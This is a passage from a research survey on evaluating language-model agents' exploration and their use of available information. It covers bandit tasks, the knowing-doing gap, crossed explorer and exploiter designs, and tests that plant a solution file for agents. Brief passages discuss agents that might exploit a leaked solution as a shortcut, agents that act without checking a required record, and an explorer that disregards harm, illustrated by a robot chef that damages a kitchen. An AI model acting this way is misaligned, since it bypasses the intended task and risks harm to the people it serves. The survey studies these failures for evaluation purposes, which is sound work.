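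Another problem is that the values are inferred from the same agent's choices, so consistent mistakes look like preferences. If an agent always took the safe option after seeing a 10, the fitting procedure would infer that it prefers 5 to 10, and its belief-action gap would disappear. The gap also tends to be smaller when the fitted values predict the agent's moves better, since it is zero whenever the agent takes the move that the values and the belief favour. The values fitted after reasoning predicted 45.2% of moves in held-out states, while those fitted before reasoning predicted only 29.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions.

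Okcu and colleagues caution against comparing these two percentages directly, because the model's choices were much less evenly spread over the four directions before reasoning than after. When they varied how sharply the formula turns values into choices, the gap still fell after reasoning at every setting, but this check doesn't hold the values fixed.

A related control, in a separate four-room grid, fitted the values to the moves of a planner that always finds a shortest path, instead of to the agent's moves. This raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations therefore support a much clearer ranking of good and bad moves than the agent's behaviour shows. The gaps in the table, however, use values fitted to the agent. A stricter test would use the planner's values, hold the belief fixed within each decision, and change only the action, from the one chosen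 before reasoning to the one chosen after. Any fall in the gap would then be due to better choices.

### Decodable information and used information

A probe can show that a fact is recoverable from a model's activations, but not that the fact influences the model's choice. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a simple classifier trained on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B distinguished hazardous from harmless patient cases with a score of 98.2%, while the model's written answers detected only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper describes this difference of 53 percentage points as a gap between what the model knows and what it does.

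The subtraction is questionable because the two figures measure different things. The 98.2% is the chance that the classifier ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one. The 45.1% is a detection rate, which depends on the model's threshold for raising an alarm. The classifier also learned from labelled examples, so some of the knowledge about which patterns indicate a hazard may come from its training.

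Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show only what can be decoded, and they looked for causal evidence by changing parts of the process. In one test, they edited activations near the end of the reasoning, where a classifier could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random pattern. Even replacing the activations of the last 12 tokens with those from another decision produced the intended move in only 20.8% of cases. They note that other layers or edits might have worked, so these failures don't show that the model ignores the information.

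Changing the text had a much larger effect. The researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another and made the model choose a move immediately. On average, the model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had originally chosen for that prompt. The model often followed the borrowed reasoning even though the prompt still showed the agent's true position. It had no opportunity to continue reasoning and notice the mismatch.

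### Asking the model what it knows

An evaluator can ask the model directly instead of using probes. Okcu and colleagues examined three decisions in which the model walked into a wall. When they asked separately whether the way was blocked, it correctly answered yes each time. This is the paper's most direct example of a model that has the relevant fact and chooses against it, but it rests on only three cases, which the researchers picked because they were failures. They also point out that a separate question may make the model retrieve something it didn't consult during the original decision.

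The same questions are more informative when the researchers ask them repeatedly during the reasoning. Of 682 times the preferred move changed, the accuracy of the model's answers about nearby walls, the key and the door changed in only 14. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct throughout. But choosing a route also requires planning, so correct answers about adjacent walls don't prove that the model knew the best move.

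### The knowing-doing gap

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, compare an agent's action with the reasoning it writes just beforehand. They told Gemma 2 27B to play bandits with the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which gives each arm the score

$$\text{average reward} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is how often the agent has tried that arm. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, so an untried arm has an infinite score. In each round, the model had to write down the algorithm, calculate the scores and choose an arm accordingly. It played 64 bandits for 50 rounds each.

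The researchers counted the reasoning as correct if the model's calculated scores ranked the right arm first, even if the arithmetic was rough. They called an action optimal if it had the highest true score, and greedy if it had the highest score only among the arms already tried. The table gives the percentage of all decisions in each category.

| Reasoning | Greedy action | Optimal action | Other action |
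|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Incorrect | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Schmied and colleagues call the difference between correct reasoning and the action that follows the *knowing-doing gap*. The "correct" row adds up to about 90%, although the main text gives 87% and the appendix 89%. When its reasoning was correct, the model chose the optimal arm only 24% of the time and the greedy one 64% of the time. The reasoning still seems to have made some difference, since only about 6% of actions were optimal when the reasoning was wrong.

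These figures show that the model failed to follow a rule that required it to explore. They don't show that it disregarded the rewards it had seen, because by this definition an action can be greedy only while some arms are untried. Once every arm has been tried, the best tried arm is also the best overall. The history-based split would count the reward the model missed on untried arms as exploration gap, even though the model missed it by failing to act on a rule it knew.

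The researchers' example of the gap also makes the boundary between knowing and doing less clear. The model writes that the untried buttons have infinite scores, then writes that the green button, which it has already tried, has the highest score, and chooses green. Its action agrees with its written conclusion. The error occurs between the calculated scores and that conclusion, so it is as much a mistake in reasoning as a failure to act on that reasoning.

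A different test suggests that Gemma 2 27B can use rewards once it has seen them. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the model performed almost as well as the UCB algorithm when it was made to try every arm first. When one arm appeared many times in the history, the smaller Gemma 2 2B chose it again in 96% of cases, even though another arm in that history had given a higher reward. The 27B model did so in only 14%. This *frequency bias* is closer to a failure to use information than the knowing-doing gap is, because the better reward is already in the agent's history.

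Similar behaviour occurs outside bandit problems. *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that answer questions about scientific papers. A small model may correctly infer that the answer is probably in another section, but then repeat the search it just made. It may also keep searching when it already has enough evidence.

#### What training changed

Schmied and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the 2B and 9B models, which wrote out their reasoning before acting and were rewarded according to their payoffs. With ten arms, training raised the share of arms that the 2B model tried by 12%. An additional reward for trying new arms raised that share from 50% to 70%. Training also weakened frequency bias. When the history contained up to ten repetitions, the model chose the repeated arm 35% of the time, down from 70%, but the rate remained high when there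 were more repetitions.

Regret fell for the 2B model. The results for the 9B model are less clear, because the main text reports an improvement but the untrained version did better in one comparison in the appendix. The researchers suggest that the trained model may have explored too much for a run of only 50 rounds.

The abstract claims that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers measured the gap only on the 27B model, because the smaller models struggled to calculate the UCB scores, but they applied the training only to the smaller models. The higher coverage and lower regret show that the 2B model made better choices after training, but not that it became more likely to follow its own correct reasoning.

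### When the facts settle the action

Asking a model for facts can reveal unused information only if those facts are enough to determine the right action. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) turns this condition into a test that doesn't involve the model. The evaluator groups all states that have the same correct answers to the questions. The questions are sufficient if at least one action is right in every state of the group.

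Asking only whether the agent has tried the sealed option would fail this test. The answer is yes whether the option returned 10 or 0, but the best next choice differs between the two cases. Also asking what the option returned would make the questions sufficient.

Li and colleagues generated 1,200 situations that pass the test. Each contains four rules in order of priority and a record of events that shows which rules apply. Most of the systems they tested choose from a list of actions without writing any reasoning. One of them, a commercial model called JEV, answered questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly and always chose correctly when given only the facts. When given the original record, it chose correctly in only 79.1% of cases. Adding its own earlier answers to the record raised this to 96.8%, so the model could extract the necessary facts and apply the rules, but often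 failed to do both at once. This is strong evidence of unused information that doesn't depend on probes or inferred values.

GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers, chose correctly in 92.8% of these situations and gained almost nothing from its own answers. It had at least one of the four relevant facts wrong in 60 of its 86 errors, so most of its mistakes came from misreading the record.

In more natural tasks, such as household simulations and customer service, the six most accurate systems answered every factual question correctly in 73% to 85% of the cases where they chose a wrong action. But knowing those answers was not enough to choose the right action. Giving JEV the correct answers raised its accuracy by only 4 percentage points over a sample of 2,783 states. In one household simulation, telling it the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or going to an appliance, raised its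 accuracy by 16.3 points. Li and colleagues also calculated the consequences of GPT-6.1's choices that were marked wrong in three simulators. Of those it made after answering the questions correctly, between 34% and 96% were as good as the choices on the answer key.

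## Testing exploration and exploitation in separate tasks

An evaluator can test exploration and exploitation separately by holding one fixed and varying the other, without estimating an agent's beliefs or writing a perfect planner. To test exploitation, the evaluator gives every agent the same prepared history and asks only for the best next choice. To test exploration, the evaluator lets each agent gather data, then passes that data to the same fixed second agent, the exploiter, which tries to earn reward with it.

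### Every history with every exploiter

The full crossed design gives each explorer's history to each exploiter. Suppose the never-try and one-try agents each play ten rounds with the safe and sealed options. An exploiter then reads the history and makes one more choice. One exploiter ignores the history and always takes the safe option, while the other takes whichever option looks better given that history. The table gives the expected reward of this last choice.

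| History from | Exploiter that ignores it | Exploiter that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Never-try agent | 5 | 5 |
| One-try agent | 5 | 7 |

If the two agents made this last choice themselves, both would take the safe option and earn 5. They differ in the right-hand column because only the one-try agent's history helps a competent exploiter.

Comparing two histories under the same exploiter shows which explorer gathered more useful data for that exploiter, and comparing two exploiters on the same history shows which uses it better. Either comparison can fail if the component held fixed is poor. The exploiter that ignores everything makes the two explorers look equally good, and the never-try agent's empty history makes the two exploiters look equally good.

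Let Y_ij be the average return that exploiter j earns with explorer i's history. The interaction

$$(Y_{ij} - Y_{kj}) - (Y_{il} - Y_{kl})$$

measures how much more exploiter j gains than exploiter l from having explorer i's history instead of explorer k's. In the example it is (7 − 5) − (5 − 5) = 2, the value of a free look inside the sealed option. With real agents, an interaction can also arise because an exploiter understands one explorer's notes better than another's.

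The crossed design also includes each agent's result with its own history. If another exploiter earns more on average from that history, the agent failed to collect some of the available reward. If the agent earns more with another agent's history, its own exploration was limiting its reward. These comparisons don't give the full size of either gap, because even the best exploiter in the test may fall short of a perfect one, as did the language model that Grams and colleagues tried.

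### Choosing from a prepared history

In a paper at the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Harris and Slivkins test exploration and exploitation separately. Their simplest exploitation task is a bandit with five arms. The model receives a list of past rewards, with the same number for each arm, and must name the arm with the highest average. The list determines the correct answer, so the evaluator needs no planner and luck doesn't affect the score.

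GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse as the list grew longer and as the two best averages came closer together. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes. The older models' errors partly explain why they failed in complete bandit games, since they couldn't reliably find the best arm in a raw list even when they didn't need to explore.

A harder task is the contextual bandit, in which the best arm depends on something the agent sees before choosing. Here, numbers on a screen affect each button's payoff. The history gives a noisy payoff for every button in every past round, including the buttons that an ordinary player would not have pressed. The model must pick the button with the highest expected payoff for a new set of numbers. Because of the noise, even an excellent statistician will sometimes be wrong, so Harris and Slivkins compare the models with linear regression, a standard method that fits a straight-line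 relation between the numbers and each button's payoff.

With two buttons, one number and 50 past rounds, GPT-4 was almost always right. Accuracy fell as the researchers added buttons and numbers. They tried three ways of shortening the history:

- keeping only the past rounds whose numbers were closest to the new ones;
- grouping similar rounds and giving the average payoffs of each group;
- grouping the rounds and then keeping only the closest groups.

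GPT-4 chose correctly in about 80% to 90% of cases when given these summaries in a task with two buttons, two numbers and 4,000 past rounds, a history too long for its context window. Accuracy fell to between 60% and 85% when it also reasoned in writing. With five buttons, five numbers and 1,000 rounds, GPT-4o did little better than random guessing when it saw the group averages. Its accuracy was about 50% with the closest rounds and 60% with the closest groups, well below that of linear regression.

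Letting a model write and run Python code helped on the small numerical task. GPT-4 with this tool beat GPT-5.2 without it, but the experiment took more than six hours and cost about $70, compared with less than five minutes and a few dollars without the tool. On a text task, where the model saw items in a room and chose among actions such as eating the food, GPT-4o did worst when it could run code. The payoffs in that task weren't linear, yet linear regression chose correctly in 70% of cases and beat every language model set-up, including those with GPT-5.2.

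This is good evidence of unused information, because a simple program made better use of the same history. But it doesn't show that the models disregarded the data, since they may have chosen a poor method or made mistakes in applying it. Regression also has an advantage in the numerical tasks because it assumes a linear relation, which is correct but not mentioned in the prompt. The text task removes that advantage. Where a summary raised accuracy, the program that wrote it had already done part of the exploitation, so the score reflects the model and the program together.

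#### Where the history comes from

The results also depend on how the history was produced. In a small 2024 experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and standard algorithms 50 bandit histories of 30 rounds from each of three sources. With one prompt that asked for written reasoning, GPT-3.5 chose the arm with the best average so far in 50% of cases when the earlier choices were random, 58% when they came from Thompson sampling, and 84% when they came from the UCB algorithm. An evaluator who used only one source could have reached quite different conclusions about how greedy the model is, depending on the source.

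These games were supposed to last 100 rounds, so choosing another arm could also have been sensible exploration. As in the grid tests, telling the agent that only the next choice counts would rule out this explanation.

### Gathering data for a fixed exploiter

To test exploration, Harris and Slivkins asked language models to propose a short list of actions from a very large set. An algorithm called UCB1 then tried the listed actions for 1,000 rounds and learned which gave the highest reward. Because they used the same algorithm for every list, differences in reward came from the proposals.

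In one task, the actions were 1,682 films and the rewards were based on ratings from 943 users. With ten films proposed by the small model Mistral-7B, UCB1 scored about 735 out of a possible 1,000, compared with 570 with ten random films. With 19 proposals from Mistral-7B, it scored 675, compared with 617 with one random film from each of 19 genres. A longer list gives UCB1 more films to test in the same number of rounds, so the score depends on how quickly UCB1 identifies the better films as well as on the quality of the proposals.

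In another task, GPT-4o read the abstract of a scientific paper and proposed titles, which were rewarded for how similar in meaning they were to the real one. Five proposals gave average rewards between 0.68 and 0.83 across six fields of physics and mathematics. A search program scored between 0.39 and 0.52, but it could only pick from the titles of other papers, while GPT-4o could write one to fit the abstract.

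The models do well here because they can draw on prior knowledge of films and papers. They get no reward feedback while making their proposals, so the tasks don't test whether an agent identifies and seeks out the information it lacks, and a model that excels at them could still behave like the never-try agent.

#### Exploring a world before the task arrives

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested exploration in *Look Before You Leap* by placing agents in three kinds of text-based world (households, science experiments and a crafting game) with no task and at most 100 steps to look around. A program extracted a list of checkpoints (places, objects and possible actions) from each world's internal data, then searched the transcript to see which ones the agent had discovered. *Exploration checkpoint coverage* is the fraction of checkpoints the agent discovered.

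Each explorer then wrote a summary of what it had learned. A fixed exploiter, the small model Qwen3-4B, received the summary before attempting a task in the same world. The table gives averages for the three kinds of world. The last column compares Qwen3-4B's success rates with and without a summary.

| Explorer | Coverage | Change in success, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |
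| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 12.6% | −1.2 |

Task training, which is reinforcement learning that rewards the model only for completing tasks, reduced Qwen3-4B's coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%. After one step in a bedroom, a task-trained model had discovered nothing but declared that it was done. A model that Ye and colleagues had also rewarded for coverage spent 49 steps in the same room, opening drawers and testing what it could pick up, and reached 87% coverage.

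However, coverage does not reliably indicate usefulness, since it counts a checkpoint the same whether or not any later task depends on it. Qwen3-4B explored less after task training, but its summaries lowered success by only 0.8 points instead of 2.2.

Poor exploration can make the exploiter perform worse than it would with no exploration. In the household tasks, summaries written after only ten steps lowered Qwen3-4B's success, even when the coverage-trained model wrote them. The drop also reflects a flaw in the exploiter, since an ideal one would ignore an unhelpful summary.

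The evidence for harm is suggestive but not strong. The 2.2-point drop over the 274 household tasks amounts to six tasks. The changes are negative for all five open-model explorers in all three kinds of world, which looks systematic, but an unusually good baseline without summaries would have lowered them all. The Qwen2.5-7B row is also doubtful because its three changes exactly match those Ye and colleagues report elsewhere for the same model using its own summaries. Qwen3-4B may therefore not have been the exploiter in that row.

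#### Reading another agent's notes

Because Qwen3-4B received summaries instead of transcripts, its success depended on both what the explorer found and how well the explorer wrote. Claude's summaries may have contained general advice about household tasks that Claude could have given without exploring. An evaluator could check this by giving Qwen3-4B a summary that Claude wrote without entering the world.

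Using raw transcripts would remove differences in writing, but a small exploiter may be unable to process 100 steps of text. One fixed model could instead summarise every transcript, although it may leave out important details. Running the exploiter separately on transcripts and summaries would show how much the result depends on the format. If an explorer's notes help the model that wrote them but no other, the notes probably contained the information in a form that the others couldn't use.

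### Asking what the agent learned

A quiz can test whether an agent retained what it saw before the agent has to act on that information. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) developed such a quiz, called Task2Quiz, in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* Agents first carry out tasks in a text game. The designers choose these tasks so that together they lead agents to every reachable room and object. They then quiz the agents about where things are, how rooms connect, which key fits which lock, and whether a box or door is locked.

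A program compares the questions with the agent's moves. If the agent never visited the kitchen, for example, the correct answer to a question about an apple there becomes "non-answerable". The test has 30 game worlds, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions. The table gives the results for agents that kept their whole history in the context window.

| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz answers correct |
|---|---|---|
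| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

Qwen3-32B completed the fewest tasks but had the highest quiz score. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor guide to how well an agent understands its environment. The scoring could also explain the result, because an agent that fails its tasks may see less of its environment, which makes "non-answerable" the right answer to more questions. A cautious model can then score well without knowing much.

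The same feature weakens their claim that too little exploration is the main obstacle. They base it on the agents' low scores (28% to 44% in the table) on questions about hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked. But an agent that never tried the box would still get the point by answering "non-answerable". A wrong answer therefore means that the agent forgot or misread what it saw, or claimed to know something it had never checked. To measure exploration separately, an evaluator should report the share of questions that became answerable and the accuracy on answerable and non-answerable questions.

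The comparison of memory systems is more relevant to lost information. Liu and colleagues replaced the full history with one of three systems that store and retrieve selected notes. Task success fell by 7 to 22 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and system, and quiz scores fell in seven of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the notes leave out details the agent later needs.

### When both jobs compete

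An agent that succeeds in separate tasks may still fail when it has to decide for itself whether to explore or exploit. In the small crossed experiment, GPT-3.5 made choices within the range of the standard algorithms with two of the prompts, but failed in complete games with both. Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that single decisions were not enough to show whether a model was too greedy or spread its choices too evenly.

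Complete games have the opposite weakness, because a good reward can hide failures, as it did with GPT-4's basic prompt. Of ten GPT-4 set-ups that played 100 rounds, only one both kept trying the best arm and narrowed its choices to the better arms. Its median score was 0.47, while four set-ups that failed to do both had median scores between 0.60 and 0.70.

*Failing to Explore* includes more recent tasks that combine exploration and exploitation. In TreeSearch, a model explores a branching tree of hidden rewards. Some branches start well but hardly improve, while others start poorly and lead to the highest rewards. Models often picked a branch and followed it to the end, even when its rewards were low. With 36 queries, GPT-5 found a reward of 0.58 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. A few lines of code that usually continue from the best nodes found so far, but sometimes try others, found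 0.94. GPT-5-mini, which made no mistakes with the prepared bandit histories, found 0.67, or 0.53 when it reasoned first. The two tasks differ in too many ways to show that competition between exploring and exploiting caused the drop, but GPT-5-mini's perfect exploitation in the bandit task didn't carry over to TreeSearch.

The same researchers found that models did better when they split a fixed number of queries among several independent attempts and kept the best result. Splitting can't help an ideal searcher, who could make the same queries in a single attempt and would have more information while making them. The improvement suggests that the models' own histories made their searches worse, perhaps by leading them to stick with an early choice. Replacing the full history with periodic summaries also helped.

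#### Not exploring because exploitation fails

An agent may avoid exploring because it can't use what it finds. Norman and Clune (2023) show in *First-Explore, then Exploit* how training can produce this behaviour. In one of their bandits, the first arm always pays 0.5. The other arms pay 0 on average, but at least one of them usually pays more than 0.5. An untrained agent can't reliably return to the best arm it has found, so exploring lowers its total reward and it learns to stop exploring. It then makes no discoveries from which it could learn to exploit.

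RL², an established method that trains one policy on total reward, failed in this way in four of five training runs. Those agents chose only the first arm and earned exactly 50 over 100 pulls. Norman and Clune instead train one policy to explore and another to exploit, and reward the explorer only for how well the exploiter does afterwards. Their method, First-Explore, earned 127.7 on average, compared with 56.1 for RL² and 123.3 for Thompson sampling. RL² also did well when the first arm gave a reward of 0, so that exploring no longer meant giving up a guaranteed reward.

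The sealed option has the same structure. The one-try agent earns less than the never-try agent, so training on total reward favours never trying. The never-try agent may therefore fail to use information as well as fail to gather it, but only the failure to gather it is visible in its own games. An evaluator can test whether the agent uses information by giving it a prepared history in which the sealed option paid 10. If the agent still takes the safe option in an announced last round, teaching it to explore won't be enough.

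#### The best explorer depends on who exploits

An agent that explores well for a separate exploiter may behave badly when its own rewards count. In the last round, for example, an explorer that only informs the exploiter should choose the untried sealed option, which is the wrong choice for an agent that both explores and exploits. Norman and Clune's explorer likewise earned almost nothing in roughly its first ten pulls. They warn that such an explorer has no reason to avoid harmful actions, since penalties don't affect its training objective. A robot chef that tries out recipes this way might damage the kitchen.

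*Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv, 2024) presents an economic model of a decision-maker who invests in one of two projects and can research the other at the same time. In the long run, this decision-maker settles on the better project, whereas one who can learn only about the current investment may stay with the worse project permanently.

Separating research from investment also changes the best research strategy. In a classical bandit with independent arms and discounted rewards, an optimal agent can score each arm based on that arm alone, using the Gittins index, and pick the highest. No such score works when research and investment are separate, because the value of information about one project depends on whether it could change the choice between the two. If one project becomes more likely to succeed, that can make it better to research the other,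 which never happens in the classical problem. An agent trained to balance exploration and exploitation can therefore lose points on a separate exploration test for choices that are optimal in its normal work.

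## Planting useful information to see whether the agent acts on it

An evaluator who gives an agent a prepared history and asks for a choice based on it has already shown the agent which information matters. In ordinary work, the agent has to notice for itself which information is useful. An evaluator can test this by planting information of known value in the agent's environment, then logging whether the agent sees it and whether it acts on it.

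### Solution injection

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer and colleagues use a method they call solution injection, which plants a complete solution to the task. The agent must be able to find this solution through its normal actions and should succeed by following it.

The researchers adapted three existing benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs such as processing data, and SWE-Bench Verified asks agents to fix reported faults in real software. In both, they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. AppWorld consists of everyday digital tasks, such as sending messages through simulated apps. There they added a command described in its help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

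A run counts as a discovery if the solution appears in the output of one of the agent's commands, for example when a directory listing includes the file's name. It counts as an interaction if the agent then issues a command that names the file or calls the solution command. Each agent attempts each task n times, usually ten. If c of those attempts include an interaction, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen attempts includes one is

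$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

*Interaction@k* is the average of this over all tasks. *Discovery@k* uses the same formula, except that c is the number of attempts in which the agent discovered the solution. If an agent interacts with the solution in four of ten attempts, the formula gives 40% for k = 1, 67% for k = 2 and 100% for k = 10.

An evaluator looking for unused information should use k = 1, which gives the share of all runs in which the agent interacts with the solution. With a larger k, an agent that usually ignores the solution gets full credit for opening it once. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had an interaction@10 of 82.5% but an interaction@1 of 37.1%.

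The table gives the percentage of runs that discovered the solution, followed by the percentage that interacted with it.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.7 | Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2 / 37.1 | 78.6 / 49.9 | 79.7 / 50.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2 / 17.4 | 53.4 / 5.9 | 93.9 / 14.8 |
| AppWorld | 97.5 / 0.5 | 100.0 / 0.3 | 90.8 / 6.3 |

The second figure includes runs that never saw the solution. Dividing it by the first gives the interaction rate among runs that saw it. On Terminal-Bench, this rate is 46% for gpt-oss-120b and about 63% for the other two models. The paper's conclusion that agents ignore most of the solutions they discover therefore doesn't hold for those two models on Terminal-Bench. It holds for all three models on SWE-Bench, where the rate is at most 18%, and on AppWorld, where it is at most 7%. None of these models is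 among today's strongest, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

### What makes agents more likely to act

On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b acted more often on the solutions it discovered when its reasoning effort was higher. Among runs that discovered the solution, it interacted with the solution in 17.65% at low effort, 36.68% at medium and 45.69% at high. On AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at every setting.

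By contrast, giving the model a file editor in addition to the command line lowered its interaction rate. The researchers ran SWE-Bench with two scaffolds, which are programs that pass an agent's commands to the computer and return the results. The editor reduced gpt-oss-120b's rate from 16.0% to 8.4% of runs with the SWE-agent scaffold and from 17.4% to 11.3% with the Terminus scaffold. The researchers suggest that a model with an editor starts editing without looking around first.

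However, the editor also raised SWE-agent's success rate on the ordinary benchmark, without a planted solution, from 5.8% to 50.8%. According to the abstract, the configurations with the most interaction also perform best on the ordinary benchmarks. This was true of the prompts compared on Terminal-Bench, but not of the tools.

With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 23.1% of Terminal-Bench runs. This rose to 37.1% when the prompt required it to investigate every file it discovered before starting the task. The main results use this stricter prompt. Even with it, the model ignored the solution in more than half of the runs in which it saw it.

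Training on a narrow range of tasks may also make agents less responsive to planted solutions. Versions of Command A Reasoning trained on AppWorld tasks solved 44.2% of AppWorld tasks at the first attempt, compared with 34.5% for versions trained on a broader range of command-line tasks. But they interacted with the planted solution in only 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3%. On SWE-Bench, however, training on software tasks gave a higher interaction rate than the command-line training did (21.5% compared with 14.8%), although this comparison rests on a single training run. The researchers also tried three ways of training models to respond to unexpected information, such as removing files partway through a task and then restoring them, but none raised the interaction rate.

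### How much value went unused

The researchers don't calculate unused value, but their results allow a rough estimate. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b succeeded in 44.5% of runs without a planted solution and 55.9% with one, so the realised value was 11.4 percentage points. If every run that saw the solution had followed it and succeeded, the success rate would have been at least 81.2%, a rise of at least 36.7 points. On that assumption, the agent realised at most 31% of the available value.

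The assumption is too generous, because opening the solution doesn't guarantee success. When the prompt told the model to find solution.sh and run it, the model interacted with the file in 95% of runs but succeeded in only 81.67%. If the runs that saw the solution had succeeded at this rate, and the others at the original 44.5%, overall success would have been about 75%. On that estimate, the available value was about 30 points, and the model still realised only 38% of it.

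This calculation isn't reliable when the change in success is small. On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b's success rose by 2.6 points although it called the solution command in only 0.5% of runs. Those runs can't account for the rise, so most of it is probably due to chance.

Interaction is also only a rough sign of use. A command that deletes solution.sh counts as an interaction because it names the file, but a command that prints every file in the directory doesn't count, even though it reveals the solution. Agents interacted with the solution in 37.1% of Terminal-Bench runs. If those runs would otherwise have succeeded at the average rate of 44.5%, perfect use of the solution would have raised the overall success rate by about 21 percentage points. The actual gain was 11.4 points, so in some runs the agent probably opened the solution without benefiting from it.

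A solution that takes effort to use is also worth less. gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate stayed at 37% to 38% when the researchers rewrote the solution as a commented README file or split it across two files. When they encrypted the file and supplied decryption instructions, interaction fell to 19.6%. Success fell to 37.9%, lower than without any planted solution, perhaps because decryption took effort the agent needed for the task. Ignoring the encrypted file could therefore have been the better choice.

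### Inattention or restraint

An agent may notice a ready-made solution but decide not to use it because it regards copying as cheating or distrusts text of unknown origin. A calculation based only on task success counts this decision as unused value.

To check whether agents were deliberately holding back, Engländer and colleagues examined the runs in which gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 discovered the solution but didn't interact with it. They used GLM-4.7 to classify the agent's written reasoning in the three turns after each discovery. The classifier found no runs in which the agent suspected a trap, and at most 4.9% in which the agent preferred to solve the task itself. In more than 96% of these runs on SWE-Bench, the agent's reasoning didn't mention the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution without planning to use it in 44.6% of these runs. An agent can hold back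 without writing down why, so some of these agents could still have done so.

The tests with different file names are stronger evidence against restraint. An agent that avoided solution.sh because it looked like a leaked answer should be more willing to open README.md, a common name for a file of instructions. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution about equally often under both names, in 37.1% and 37.5% of runs. The prompt had also told it to examine every file, so inattention is the more likely explanation there. On SWE-Bench, the name SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md had an interaction rate of 7.0%, compared with 8.4% for SOLUTION.sh. That result is harder to interpret because such an insistent name could itself make an agent suspicious.

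Other tests varied how directly the researchers pointed to the solution. When they asked the agent, at the moment of discovery, whether anything it had observed might be relevant, interaction on Terminal-Bench rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. Telling it outright to run the file raised the rate to 95%. The model can therefore use a solution when prompted, but the 95% result doesn't show whether it otherwise leaves the file unused through inattention or restraint, because the instruction both draws attention to the file and gives permission to use it.

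A better test would tell the agent in advance that it may use anything it finds, without mentioning the file. An evaluator could also plant information that is clearly fair to use, such as a note that a program's settings have moved to another folder.

### Taking information away

An evaluator can also remove information that an agent needs. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes 43 cases in which three tool-using agents had to decide whether to take an action that depended on certain records. When the researchers made one decisive record unavailable, the agents took the action 37 to 45 percentage points less often. In 22 of the cases, the researchers also altered a record so that it ruled out the action, which reduced the rate by 55 to 70 points.

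The records therefore influenced the agents' actions, but the agents still acted in 47% to 54% of completed runs without the decisive record. Planting helpful information wouldn't reveal this fault, because an agent that acts without checking would still take the right action. In 65 of the 66 runs in which the agents acted without the record, they called the tool that should have returned it, but the logs don't establish that they noticed the record was missing before they acted.

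### Finding the target without a planted solution

Researchers can make a similar separation in ordinary search tasks if they know what the agent needed to find. In *You Know What I Mean*, Fuchs, Katz and Goldberg (2026) collected 400 developer conversations that linked to an item on GitHub. They replaced each link with an indirect reference, such as "I opened a ticket for this". The agent had to find the item with search tools, and the main test allowed ten tool calls.

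If the agent fails, the log records whether its search ever returned the right item. Among the stronger models, 70% to 92% of failures occurred before the search returned the item. Once it had, these models chose the item in 87% to 91% of runs. On a subset of 280 conversations, the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, rose from 23% with one tool call to 74% with sixteen, which also suggests that finding the item was the main difficulty.

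The log probably misses some discoveries, though. Grok 4.1 gave the right answer in 54.0% of runs, but the log shows the item surfacing in only 38.5%. It must have identified some items another way, perhaps from text in other search results. If the log also missed discoveries in failed runs, some failures counted as coming before the item surfaced came after the agent had found it. Gemini 3 Flash's figures don't show the same problem, since the item surfaced in 75.0% of runs and the answer was right in 67.0%. According to the log, 70.5% of its failures came before the item surfaced.

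#### Documents found but not used

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on 830 difficult questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked the documents that contain enough information to derive each answer. A failed attempt has a *retrieval gap* if the agent's searches returned none of these documents, and a *utilisation gap* if they returned at least one.

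Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of failures for five of the agents and 48% for the sixth, Kimi K2.6. On the 366 questions where some agents found a marked document and others didn't, the agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others.

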